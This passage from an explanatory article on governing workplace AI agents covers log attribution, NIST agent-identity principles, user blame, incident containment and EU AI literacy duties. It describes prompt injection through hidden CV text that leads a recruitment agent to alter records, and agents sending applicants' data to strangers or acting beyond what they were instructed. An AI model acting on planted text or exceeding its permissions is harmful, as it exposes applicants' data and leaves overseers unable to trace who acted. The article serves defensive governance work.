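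### Whose action do the logs show?

Suppose an applicant with four years' experience complains about a rejection. The mail log shows that the coordinator sent it, but not that the agent had written "4 months" in the table or that the coordinator had relied on that row. To an investigator, the coordinator appears to have turned down a qualified person for no reason. To address this problem, Zeltser calls for better records of what AI tools suggested.

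If the agent instead sends the rejection itself from the coordinator's account, the log records an action by the coordinator that the coordinator may never have seen. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell AI agent activity from human activity.

NIST, the US standards agency, is working on this second problem. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* to ask industry questions such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to issue and cancel its keys. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on the more than 600 responses, warns against giving agents a person's login details or running them in a person's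 local account. Both practices let the agent impersonate its user, which makes it hard to prove afterwards who made a payment or shared a health record.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to cancel, and its actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans a practice guide with working examples, but the project is still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for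 AI.) Employers therefore have no finished standard to ask vendors for, but they can ask whether a product's logs distinguish the agent's actions from its user's.

Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, proposes a rule for agents' identities in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets, acts under its own identity. An agent that does a task for one person, as the recruitment agent would, also has its own identity, but each request carries that person's identity too. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do, and the logs show both identities.

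Even perfect identities wouldn't explain the first rejection, because the coordinator did send it. For decisions that affect people, the policy should require staff to keep the agent's output with the decision. In recruitment, staff could save the finished table in the vacancy's file with the request, the date and the model version.

The agencies want logs of prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning and actions, but warn that these can grow very large and that much of the content may be repetitive. The logs would also contain text from every CV, so they need access limits and a deletion date, like any other store of applicants' data. The most important requirement is that the agent has no permission to change the logs.

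### When is it fair to hold the user responsible?

There is a good case for holding the coordinator responsible. The coordinator chose to delegate the task, knows what a good result looks like, and benefits from the time saved. If nobody answered for an agent's mistakes, staff would have less reason to limit its access or check its work, and a rejected applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation. Managers answer for work they delegate to junior staff, including mistakes they didn't see.

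The comparison with a manager is weaker than it looks. A manager can ask a junior employee what happened, and the employee can answer from memory and usually shares the blame. The coordinator didn't choose the model, may not know that it changed last week, and can't see white text in a CV. In the experiments on supervision, most people missed most attacks. Holding them responsible wouldn't have made the attacks easier to see, and it would have taken pressure off the administrators and vendors who could limit the damage. According to NIST's post, once approval fatigue sets in, people's clicks no longer provide the accountability that approval requests are meant to create.

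Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "responsible". It can mean having a duty to explain, report and help correct a mistake, or it can mean being to blame for it. The coordinator can carry out this duty whatever caused the mistake. Blame is fair only if the coordinator knew the rule, could have seen the problem at the time and had a practical way to avoid it.

If the coordinator connected a whole mailbox after being told to use a folder, they deserve some blame, although the employer should also ask why its software allowed the connection. The coordinator is not to blame if hidden text led the agent to change a row in the table. Blame is harder to assign if the coordinator approved an email to a stranger while the address was on the screen. The approval looks careless if it was one of 11 requests that day, but if it was the two hundredth, whoever designed the process shares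 the fault.

When an agent makes a mistake that nobody could reasonably have prevented, the employer should bear the cost, since it chose to use agents and gains from them. The applicants will normally hold the company responsible anyway, whichever employee ran the agent. Putting this in the written policy gives staff one less reason to hide a run that went wrong.

### Containing and reporting an incident

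On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that companies using agents can apply them too. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits. They define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. The first definition excludes harm from prompt injection, because the agent was following somebody's instructions.

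That distinction helps investigators but would be a poor rule for staff. When the recruitment agent asked to visit a website about a forklift certificate, the coordinator couldn't tell whether planted text had prompted the request. An employer should have one phone number for both kinds of incident, and for near-misses such as a strange request that someone refused.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps that include shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. Containing an office agent requires more than stopping the run. The security team should disable the agent's account and cancel its keys, since other programs may still be able to use them. It should pause scheduled tasks and colleagues' runs that read the same material. It then needs to copy the provider's records before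 they expire, which may be within 30 days, and check memory and shared files for anything the agent saved that would affect later runs.

The policy should also name the person who decides whom to notify outside the company, because the coordinator is in no position to make that decision. If an agent sends 33 applications to a stranger, European and British data protection law generally gives the employer 72 hours to notify the regulator, and the employer may have to tell the applicants as well. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the US practices leave the victims of such incidents exposed.

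A company's own agent can cause an incident, or the company can be affected by someone else's. The gym in Australia used no agent of its own when Andrew's agent cancelled a member's place. One of the US practices is to set up a channel for incoming reports, and even a small company can publish an address where outsiders can report what its agent has done to them.

### What the law requires staff to know

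The general duty on staff competence in the European Union's AI Act became weaker in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the change to Article 4. Organisations previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee any particular level in any individual. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July.

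The duty still covers every organisation that uses AI at work, whatever its size, and includes contractors who use AI on its behalf. *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the Act doesn't require a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer, but organisations must take account of what their staff already know and how they use the system. A general talk about chatbots would therefore be weak training for a coordinator whose agent can change company records. The regulator advises employers to document what they do, and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

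Employers that use AI in recruitment may have a stricter duty. The Act as passed in 2024 classes systems that filter job applications as high-risk, and requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The July amendment extended the deadlines for complying with the rules on high-risk systems.

Neither the United States nor Britain appears to have a general equivalent of Article 4. US law requires security training in particular settings, including federal agencies and healthcare. British data protection law requires organisations to protect personal data with suitable measures, which in practice include training, but it doesn't mention AI literacy. The six agencies' line about literacy is advice. Companies in either country may still come under the European rule, because the Act also covers organisations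 outside the EU whose AI systems' output is used there. A British distributor whose agent reads CVs for a warehouse in Rotterdam would probably have to train the coordinator.
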